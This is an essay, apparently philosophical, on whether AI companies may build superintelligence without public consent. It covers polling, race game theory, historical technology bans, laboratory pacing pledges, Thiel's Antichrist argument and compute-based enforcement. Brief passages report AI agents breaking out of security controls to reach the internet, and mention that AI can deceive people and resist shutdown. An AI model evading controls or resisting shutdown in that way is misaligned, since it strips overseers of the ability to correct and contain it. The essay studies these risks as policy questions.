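| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Should companies wait to build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it? | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
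| Labow, for AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too quickly, about 25% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Which of four options should AI companies follow? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

The independent polls support the sponsored polls' main finding, that most Americans want more caution, but they do not show that most want a ban. The clearest evidence of how wording affects the answers comes from the AI Policy Institute, which described a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The standards included safeguards to stop AI from escaping human control, so people who chose them were not necessarily willing to let companies build superintelligence.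 They may have thought that rules could make it safe.

Polls also tend to find more support for a proposal when they ask about it alone than when they offer alternatives. In September 2026, Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support for a bill that would pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University Poll included slowing down as an option, and only 30% said companies should stop. In Bryson Gillette's survey, nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development and almost two-thirds supported an immediate pause, so more than a third must have supported both.

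Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls show. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the present lack of regulation. But in the same survey, 16% of adults would let superhuman AI go ahead through normal business or as quickly as possible.

Informed consent also requires people to understand the risk. Bryson Gillette gave respondents a short description of superhuman AI, which said that critics warned of extreme risks and supporters promised enormous benefits. Of the people who did well in a quiz about AI's abilities, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who did badly. But the quiz tested whether people knew that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly measured awareness of the danger.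 People who work on AI were less worried, and 52% of them supported unrestricted development.

The polls provide fairly good evidence for the third premise, at least in the United States. Most of the public there wants companies to slow down, so it has not agreed to let them go as fast as they can. People are much less sure who should decide instead. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while Labow reports that 39% trusted neither main party to handle AI better. Bryson Gillette's respondents favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators. All these polls are American, and people in poorer countries, who may have more to gain from new medicine and growth, could well answer differently.

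### Morality determined by a few

Pope Leo XIV would object to a company choosing an AI's values on its own, even if the company had solved alignment and the risk of extinction had fallen to zero. In paragraph 107 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, he writes that making AI more moral is not enough if its morality is "determined by a few", because the people who control AI would impose their own moral vision, which would become the "invisible infrastructure" of the systems. He asks for open debate about the ethics that developers build into AI, and for shared standards of social justice for judging them.

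Leo makes this demand as part of a wider argument in paragraphs 106 to 110. He defends a slower pace as care for the human family, since laws and institutions develop more slowly than technology. Without them, he warns, the people who control the data and computing power will present change as inevitable and make the rules themselves. He also appeals to subsidiarity, the Catholic principle that decisions belong as close as possible to the people they affect. He argues that communities should be able to make choices and corrections, not merely supervise standards that others have set.

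A company that publishes its model's constitution only partly meets this demand, because readers can criticise the document but cannot change it. Leo's principle is harder to apply to the risk of extinction. A village can decide whether its school uses AI, but it cannot opt out of a machine that endangers the whole world. All of humanity is the smallest group that includes everyone affected by the decision to build such a machine.

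### Would a majority be enough?

Suppose an AI system cures a common cancer next year, and 55% of Americans decide they want superintelligence as soon as possible. They would be little more than 2% of the people at risk. A worldwide majority would have a far better claim to decide, but probably still not a sufficient one. People who lose an ordinary vote can usually accept the result because they may win the next one and the law protects their lives in the meantime. If a launch of superintelligence went wrong, the people who had voted against it would have neither another chance to win nor the law's protection.

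Many countries require more than a simple majority for decisions that are hard to reverse. An amendment to the American constitution normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. In the example of the five laboratories, requiring four votes instead of three lowers the chance of approving a harmful machine from about 0.9% to 0.05%, but raises the chance of blocking a good one from about 0.9% to 8%. If good and harmful machines are equally likely, the higher threshold is better as long as approving a harmful one is more than nine times as bad as blocking a good one. Extinction is surely that much worse than blocking a good machine, which voters can still approve later.

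A high threshold for launching superintelligence is unfair to the dying, since a healthy minority could deny them a cure that most people thought was worth the risk. That is a good reason to vote again often as the evidence improves, but a launch should still require a larger majority than a delay. A simple majority can reasonably impose a delay because a later majority can end it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* is right to require scientific consensus as well as public support. Public approval of a risk does not reduce it. If experts told voters that the chance of extinction was 1% when the evidence pointed to 30%, the voters' approval would be no more valid than the consent of a patient whose surgeon had lied to her.

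Even an informed and nearly unanimous public might lack the authority to give up human control for good. Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery, because he would be giving up the freedom that entitled him to choose. A generation that put a machine permanently beyond human control would be giving up its descendants' freedom as well as its own.

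## Inevitability: "if we do not build it, someone else will"

A company that has never asked the public's permission may reply that permission is beside the point. If it stopped tomorrow, a rival would build superintelligence anyway, perhaps with less care. This reply combines three claims:

1. Someone will certainly build superintelligence.
2. If one builder holds back, nothing important changes.
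3. So a careful builder should take part.

A person can accept any of these claims and still reject the next one.

### Certain, but when?

Bostrom stated the claim about certainty most carefully in his 2009 essay *The Future of Humanity*, where he called it the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them. He allowed that it might be false, because a technology could be possible in principle but too hard to ever develop, or people could be able to develop it but never do so.

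The conjecture gives no date, so it would be just as true if superintelligence arrived in 2328 as in 2028, and most of the dispute is about which of these would be better. That superintelligence will be built eventually doesn't justify building it now, just as a murderer can't defend himself by saying his victim would have died anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity should build superintelligence someday, so they could accept the conjecture without changing their position.

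Believing that a race is inevitable can also help cause one, because a laboratory that hurries in the belief that its rivals will hurry gives them the same reason to do so. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He also rejects the idea that doom is inevitable as "a false and self-fulfilling belief", and the self-fulfilling part of that criticism applies equally to the race.

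### Does being replaceable excuse a builder?

Suppose a rival would build superintelligence if we didn't. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children, who is offered a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more zeal. If only results matter, George should obviously accept. Williams didn't find this obvious, because he thought we are each more responsible for what we do than for what others do after we refuse.

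The founders of a careful AI company are in much the same position as George, but their case is weaker because a new company adds a competitor to the race, while George would fill a post that existed anyway.

Derek Parfit described a case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. If that were an excuse, neither would have done anything wrong, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Christopher Kutz reached a similar view in *Complicity* (2000) by considering the bombing of Dresden, in which about a thousand aircraft took part and no single crew made much difference. He holds people accountable for a harm they intentionally join in causing, however little their own part changed the result. By this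 reasoning, if five laboratories built superintelligence and it caused a disaster, none would be excused because the other four would have built it anyway.

Still, taking part in something bad can be right. Oskar Schindler ran factories for the German war economy and used them to save about 1,200 Jews. Another owner would have run the factories without saving anyone. But Schindler's defence is that he used his position to save people and contributed very little to the war, not that someone else would have taken his place. His last factory, officially an arms works, delivered almost no usable ammunition. A careful AI company needs a similar defence, which means it has to make the outcome much safer while adding little to the danger.

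A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on LessWrong, offers numbers in Anthropic's defence. Suppose things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds powerful AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. On those numbers, stopping alone looks like a bad bet, but Anthropic may not get there first. If it has an even chance of doing so, taking part raises the overall chance of success from 60% to 70%, which still leaves a 30% chance of failure for people who never agreed to the gamble. If the extra competition also makes everyone rush, and this lowers the original chances to 70% and 50%, the overall chance falls back to 60% and Anthropic has achieved nothing by taking part. The defence therefore depends on how much a careful company speeds up the race, which nobody has measured.

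### A race between two builders

The claim that one builder's restraint changes nothing is partly a prediction of how rivals will respond. Axios described the laboratories' position as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Whether this description fits depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be.

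In a simple model, two builders can each race or hold back. If a race ends safely, the outcome is worth 4 to the winner and 1 to the loser, who survives under a rival's dominance. If both hold back, they develop the technology slowly and share it, which is worth 3 to each. If either races, there is a probability r of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both. When both race, each has an even chance of winning, so a safe outcome is worth 2.5 to each on average. The table shows the expected value for one builder.

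| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 1 × (1 − r) |
| Race | 4 × (1 − r) | 2.5 × (1 − r) |

If r is 10%, racing is worth 3.6 and restraint is worth 3 against a rival who holds back. Against a rival who races, racing is worth 2.25 and restraint is worth 0.9. Racing is better either way, so the builders face a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 2.25 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

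If r is 50%, racing against a rival who holds back is worth 2, compared with 3 for mutual restraint, so the best response to restraint is restraint. The best response to racing is still racing, which is worth 1.25, compared with 0.5 for holding back. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if they all stay at their posts, though each may be tempted away by a passing hare. Mutual restraint is stable once each side trusts the other, but mutual racing is stable too. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt when r passes 25%, because the value of racing against a rival who holds back, 4 × (1 − r), then falls below 3.

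The more dangerous builders think the race is, the less they need to trust each other to hold back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, then at a 50% risk, restraint is worth 3p + 0.5(1 − p) and racing is worth 2p + 1.25(1 − p), so a builder should hold back if p is above about 43%. At a 30% risk, p has to be above 84%.

The outcome depends on how much risk each side believes there is. If one government puts the risk at 5% and the other at 50%, the first will race, and the second, knowing this, will race too. Good evidence of danger could therefore encourage restraint as much as a promise would. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that promises are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. A builder who secretly intends to race still gains if the rival holds back, so he would promise restraint whether or not he meant it.

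A more realistic model would have more builders, which makes trust harder. If each of four rivals is 90% likely to hold back, the chance that they all do is only 66%. But competition may also make a catastrophe more likely, because builders in a close race skip precautions. If joining a rival's race raised the risk from 50% to more than 80%, a builder would do better to hold back, and "someone else will build it" would be a reason to stay out.

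### Technologies people have given up

If people always built whatever they could, arguments for restraint would be pointless. They don't always, as five cases from biology show.

| What people gave up | Who agreed | How well it held | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning human beings | UNESCO in 1997, the UN General Assembly in a non-binding vote in 2005, and dozens of countries by law | Nobody has ever shown that a cloned child exists | Very little: few people wanted it, and Dolly the sheep was the only success in 277 attempts |
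| Editing the genes of future children | Most countries that have a policy | A Chinese scientist broke the ban in 2018, but nobody had openly repeated his experiment by 2025 | Fairly little: testing embryos prevents many of the same diseases |
| Biological weapons | The United States alone in 1969, then nearly every country under a treaty of 1972 | The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty for about 20 years | Little for countries with nuclear weapons |
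| Some gene-splicing experiments | Eleven leading biologists asked in 1974, and their colleagues complied | No known breach before the Asilomar meeting ended the pause in February 1975 | Very little: about seven months' delay |
| Mirror bacteria | 38 scientists in December 2024 | No real test yet, since nobody can make them | Little so far: chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them |

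In 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in the hope of protecting them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, some called for a worldwide moratorium, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy banned starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. One man broke the rule, as people who believe in inevitability would predict, but no race followed. The ban may be weakening, since by 2025 American companies were raising money to develop the technique.

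Mirror bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of the scientists who warned against making them had been working towards it themselves, and stopped at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed. AI laboratories are much closer to superintelligence than those scientists were to mirror bacteria, and have far more money invested in it.

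Biological weapons are the closest comparison, because armies wanted them and rivals distrusted each other. President Nixon gave them up without waiting for the Soviet Union, and a treaty followed within three years. The biologist Matthew Meselson had pointed out to his government that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy. Restraint mattered because other countries were learning from the leader, and the same may be true of AI.

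The treaty had no inspectors, however, and the Soviet Union went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Ken Alibek, who had helped run the programme, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too, which is how a stag hunt fails when neither side can check on the other.

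The five cases also leave out failed attempts at restraint. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use shells that spread poison gas, but by the end of 1915 both sides in the First World War were using gas. Countries seem to keep such promises mainly when they don't much want the technology, and they want AI very much. Axios estimated that by July 2026 about 40% of the American stock market depended on hopes for AI. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic was expected to tell investors about a potential market of more than $30 trillion.

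People have sometimes given up technologies they could have developed, but these cases give little reason to expect them to give up superintelligence easily. Most of the cases are only a few decades old, so they don't refute Bostrom's conjecture, but many supporters of restraint are asking for a delay of roughly that length. How much a company expects to lose financially by holding back also depends partly on what it believes about the danger, because a $30 trillion market is worth much less to it if it expects the product to kill its customers.

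### The laboratories' own reasoning

Anthropic's leaders have defended taking part in AI development more fully than any of their rivals, and their position changed considerably in 2026. Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology* on 26 January, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). He asks readers to imagine his "country of geniuses" appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027, and thinks a national security adviser might call this the most serious threat in a century. Yet he recommends starting with limited rules, because heavy regulation often backfires, and saving stronger measures until there is better evidence of specific, imminent danger.

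Critics who favour restraint thought Amodei's remedy far too weak for the danger. Mowshowitz's *On the Adolescence of Technology* complains that Amodei ends by recommitting to the race on the grounds that others will go ahead regardless. Amodei's demand for evidence has the same weakness as Max More's priority for known harms, because the evidence might itself be a catastrophe.

Better evidence arrived when Claude Mythos proved good at finding security flaws. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei then argued that governments should treat advanced models like aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. He added that AI might soon be more like weaponizable nuclear material, which would call for even stricter measures.

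Laboratory employees published the petition "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out. The petition, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI could soon automate AI research and outpace human understanding, and that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" development, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that can verify a slowdown and bind everyone at once. People in a stag hunt would ask for exactly this, but by Aumann's argument, asking for it doesn't prove they would keep to it.

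The 1,224 signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most employees did not sign. By one rough count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's.

Nate Soares welcomed the petition but thought it much too soft, and wanted it to mention an option to stop. He argued that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a large chance of collapsing, someone would close it at once. Some opponents of regulation saw the petition as the first step towards international tyranny. They have a point, since tools that can slow AI could also stop it indefinitely. One signatory at OpenAI promised accelerationist followers to fight a permanent pause.

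Others suspected the companies of exaggerating their products' power or of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. O'Callahan (2026), in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, replies that every signatory he knows is sincere. This is some evidence against deliberate hype, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to protect their employer.

By September the companies were discussing an immediate slowdown. Axios's *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who believed no laboratory could continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". In a letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories to agree on a common framework for pacing development.

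In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he feared that a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside every company, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreement with China. He said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were so simple that studying them to make powerful AI safe would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument about when a delay is most useful, and it resembles Bostrom's advice to pause near the end.

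### Anthropic's six weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) restates the case for a careful builder. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that safe practices are possible and its rivals copy them. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. This account is plausible, though Amodei is not a neutral source. The account also weakens the claim that one company's restraint changes nothing, because a company that can lead its rivals towards better safety practices may be able to lead them towards a slower pace.

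Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that its own safety standards are still badly inadequate. If Mowshowitz is right about the standards, Anthropic cannot defend its work by arguing that a careful company should build superintelligence before a careless one does.

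In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

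Lifland reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The company also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants governments to consider, would delay it by about two months.

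These estimates support the view that one company can do little alone, but they don't measure everything a delay achieves. Six weeks of security work could stop a thief from copying the model, and a visible delay may make rivals more willing to slow down too. Some people doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs, and another replied that an employee would expose a pretence. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already remarked in September that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market launch. The launch went ahead on 19 November and raised $81 billion. Karpf concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself, and that independent monitors achieve little without penalties to back them up.

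Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models, in September, after one of them got around security controls and reached the internet. On the day of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence should be allowed to become. The two competitors had each slowed down within three months without a binding agreement, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

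The remaining argument for racing is about China. Amodei says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he puts the American lead at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. American companies could slow down for part of that time without having to trust China. But Amodei hopes for an extra year or two to work on alignment, which is longer than the lead, so by his own figures he needs either China's cooperation or export controls that slow China down.

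Lifland recommends an early pause, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. This plan treats the race as a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the other does too. It could fail if China's leaders thought the risk was small or the offer was a trick. In September, TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* (2026) reported that China had called pacing a "Cold War tactic".

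## Enforcement: would stopping superintelligence require tyranny?

If the United States and China agreed to stop building more powerful AI, they would still have to catch anyone who cheated, including each other. In time, superintelligence might run on equipment that anyone could buy. Some people therefore think that an authority strong enough to prevent superintelligence would be worse than the risk of building it. The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, bases this argument on biblical prophecy. The secular version starts from a paper by Nick Bostrom.

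### Thiel's Antichrist

Many Christians have expected the Antichrist, a deceiver who imitates Christ, to rule the whole world shortly before it ends. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, Thiel said that the best stories about him never quite explain why everyone submits. In *A Short Story of Antichrist* (1900), by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, a gifted philanthropist writes a bestseller about universal peace and prosperity and soon rules the world. Thiel thinks the atomic bomb provided the missing explanation, because people terrified of Armageddon will obey whoever promises to prevent it. He points to *One World or None*, a 1946 film that called for worldwide control of atomic energy. He also cites Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians, where ruin comes just as people say "peace and safety".

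His argument in the interview runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could destroy civilisation.
2. People who are frightened enough will give almost unlimited power to anyone who promises to keep them safe.
3. To stop a technology such as AI everywhere, that power would have to govern the whole world and watch what everyone does.
4. Nobody could check such a power or escape from it, so it would become a tyranny.
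5. People overlook this danger because they see world government as the cure for the others.
6. So they should fear world government more than they fear the technologies.

On the third step, Thiel says somebody would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". On the fourth, he imagines an East Germany with no West to flee to. He adds that a society without new technology would stop growing, and that people fighting over a fixed amount of wealth would turn to autocrats.

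The sixth step doesn't follow from the fifth. A neglected danger deserves more attention than it gets, but it may still be the smaller one. The third step matters most, because the argument fails if people can stop superintelligence without watching everyone.

Thiel takes some of his ideas from René Girard, who taught at Stanford when Thiel was a student there. Girard held that people copy one another's desires and so become rivals, and that communities have kept the peace by turning together on a scapegoat. He read the Gospels as exposing this by showing that the victim is innocent. Thiel concludes that crowds are mad rather than wise, and that a world state would be the biggest crowd of all. Girard also imagined the Antichrist boasting that he had brought the peace and tolerance Christianity had promised, and Thiel likewise expects the Antichrist to be a great humanitarian.

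Thiel takes two more ideas from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party in 1933. Schmitt thought that politics depends on having an enemy, and that humanity could not unite politically because it has none, "at least not on this planet". *Voyages to the End of the World*, an essay by Thiel and Sam Wolfe in First Things, quotes this in discussing the comic *Watchmen*, whose villain unites the Americans and the Soviets by faking an alien attack. In Thiel's argument, fear of technology unites people as fear of the aliens does in the comic.

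Schmitt also revived interest in the *katechon*, Greek for "what restrains". In Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, the katechon holds back a "man of lawlessness", whom Christians later identified with the Antichrist. Paul doesn't say what the katechon is. Schmitt traced it from the Roman Empire through the medieval German emperors to the Third Reich, according to Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I*. Thiel thinks American anti-communism was the katechon during the Cold War. But he also considers the United States a natural candidate for the Antichrist, because it would be the most likely centre of a world state.

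In private lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel applied all this to the debate about AI. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) quotes him as saying that this century's Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". He named Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg among the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Yudkowsky is a poor example, since he supports most technology. He replied that, as he understood it, several churches' authorities considered Thiel's view incompatible with ordinary Christian belief, according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*

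Thiel and Wolfe returned to the subject in July 2026 with *The Pope and the Antichrist*, in First Things, which argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times but mostly hinted at it. One clue is that Benedict twice mentioned the honorary doctorate that Solovyov's Antichrist holds from Tübingen. Benedict had taught there alongside Hans Küng, a liberal theologian who wanted a shared ethic to bring peace among religions, and Thiel and Wolfe suggest that Benedict saw Küng as an Antichrist figure. Fortune (2026) wrote that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like "the people who want to regulate Peter Thiel". That fairly describes the lectures, but the July essay mentions AI only once, in a list of things young people fear, and makes no argument about regulating it. Even if the essay is right about Benedict, his fears about modern belief are not evidence against a treaty on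 computer chips.

### The theologians' replies

In March 2026 Thiel gave four lectures in Rome. Antonio Spadaro, a Jesuit in the Vatican's department for culture and education, discussed them in an interview with Gressani (2026), *Pourquoi l’Église de Léon XIV dit non*. Thiel had put the chance of a third world war at well under 20%, of a just peace at perhaps 20%, and of an "unjust peace", which secures calm by sacrificing freedom, at 60%. Spadaro thinks the fear of an unjust peace has some basis, citing the Yalta agreement of 1945, which stabilized Europe by leaving half of it under Soviet rule.

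But Spadaro thinks Thiel misreads Paul. Paul was warning Christians against feeling so secure that they thought they no longer needed saving, not against peace, and he then told them to encourage one another and build one another up. Spadaro also objects that Thiel's reading leaves his opponents no way to answer, which he compares to asking a man whether he has stopped beating his wife. If "peace and safety" is the Antichrist's slogan, anyone who proposes a treaty looks like his agent, and defending the treaty makes them look even more like one.

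*Peter Thiel in Rome* (Spadaro, 2026) adds that Thiel helps to build the surveillance systems a totalitarian state would need. This doesn't refute the argument, since Thiel can be right about a danger he contributes to. But it does count against his remedy of faster and less regulated development, which would produce more such systems.

Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls Thiel a heretic "against the liberal consensus", according to Patheos' *Peter Thiel’s Political & Theological Vision* (2026). He fears that governments which adopt Palantir's technology also adopt the belief that society cannot govern itself and needs an elite to keep order. That is a reasonable worry about depending on a private company for surveillance. But Diakonos' *Christian or Heretic*, which summarises Benanti's essay, also describes Thiel as looking to "a despotic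 world government" for salvation, which is the opposite of what Thiel writes in his own texts.

The Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver, who introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas, rejects Thiel's use of the katechon. In *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (Palaver, 2025), he traces the idea to archaic religion rather than Christianity. He also thinks Girard considered sincere Christian faith a sufficient restraint and feared a new union of church and state. Since Paul never identified the restrainer, a believer could as easily apply the term to a treaty that held back a destructive machine as to American power.

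Solovyov's story doesn't support Thiel very well either. The emperor is exposed by his inability to confess Christ when an old monk asks him to, not by his peace plan. Solovyov warns people against accepting a benefactor who solves all their problems in place of God. A superintelligence that promised to end war and poverty would fit that description at least as well as a regulator would.

Thiel wants the theology because he thinks that without the Bible, people will never find a world state "scary enough" to resist, as quoted in Hot Air's *Peter Thiel's Take on the Antichrist Is Interesting* (2025). That would make the theology useful for persuading people, but it doesn't make a world state any more likely. People with no interest in the Antichrist can still worry about a worldwide police force.

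### The vulnerable world

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one mainly through luck.

Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only a large industrial effort can produce, but physicists did not know this before they studied the problem. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and they could have done so repeatedly.

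The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in important ways. At present, governments can't reliably stop small groups from committing crimes, countries can't reliably solve problems that require them all to cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that for almost any act, someone will want to do it. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, the police would have to prevent nearly every attack, which would mean watching nearly everyone. Dangers from states would require effective global government.

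Bostrom sketches a form of policing in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones, and AI would send anything suspicious to a human officer. He doesn't recommend building this now, but he says the protection it offers is a reason to want such powers, and a stronger reason the more likely his "vulnerable world" hypothesis is to be true. He also warns that a world government might become a permanent tyranny.

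Thiel and Bostrom therefore agree about what total prevention could require, but disagree about whether to fear those measures more than the weapons. Even if superintelligence is a black ball, it is not yet like easy nukes. Nobody can build it in a kitchen, because the most advanced models need enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity.

### What a halt would enforce

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes controls mainly on large computers. Developers could use no more than 10²⁷ operations to train a model and no more than 10²⁰ operations a second to run one. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Running at a realistic 40% of that speed, about 80,000 H100s would take a year to reach the training limit. Owners of large amounts of computing power would have to register it and account for its use, and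 chips could have built-in locks that stop them working without a valid licence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much lower limit because nobody knows how much computation is too much. In their book, they suggest that nobody should own more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, who work at the same institute, sets the threshold at the equivalent of 16 H100s and bans training above 10²⁴ operations, which would take 16 H100s about five years.

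Yudkowsky and Soares would also outlaw publishing research that makes AI more powerful or efficient. If a country outside the treaty built a forbidden data centre and ignored every warning, they would want other countries to destroy it, by bombing if necessary.

| Scheme | What it limits | Whom it watches |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Military use of uranium and plutonium | Reactors, enrichment plants and other nuclear sites |
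| Aguirre's limits | The largest AI models | Chip makers and large data centres |
| Draft treaty of Scher and colleagues | New training above a low limit, and some research | Chip makers, owners of even small clusters, and AI researchers |
| Bostrom's freedom tags | Any act that could cause a catastrophe | Everyone |

Nuclear safeguards show that worldwide enforcement need not affect most people's lives. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count nuclear material, install cameras and seal containers in more than 180 countries, and hardly anyone outside the industry meets one. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. With inspections, deterrence and some luck, the world has so far had neither a world government nor a nuclear war, so the film that Thiel cites was wrong to present them as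 the only choices.

Safeguards have failed too. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and the inspectors learned the programme's full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty also lets five countries keep their weapons, which many others resent, and an AI treaty led by the United States and China might be just as unequal.

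Chips are easier to control than uranium in one way, because a single Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch company. They are harder to control in other ways, because they are small, they give off no radiation, and companies already own millions of them for legitimate work. Inspectors would have to find out what the chips were doing without reading private data or stealing trade secrets.

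Aguirre's limits therefore look roughly as intrusive as nuclear safeguards, and would intrude mostly on companies. The treaty's ban on research goes further. A near precedent is America's law on nuclear secrets, which the government used in 1979 to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government gave up after six months because similar information had appeared elsewhere. People who care about free speech have good reason to dislike the research ban, and the ban might not work.

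But without it, enforcement would become steadily more intrusive. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take about 10²⁴ after ten halvings, in less than seven years, and 16 chips could train it. Chips would also get cheaper. Eventually a dangerous machine might fit on a desk, and the police would have to search homes to find it.

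Supporters of a halt would then have to choose between restricting a few thousand researchers now and watching billions of people later. Restricting the researchers is clearly better if it works, though even a strict ban would probably only slow the improvement. Thiel's third step is false for a halt that begins while superintelligence needs huge data centres, but it could become true if the halt lasted several decades. A limited period of light enforcement is worth having mainly if people use it to learn how to make superintelligence safe.

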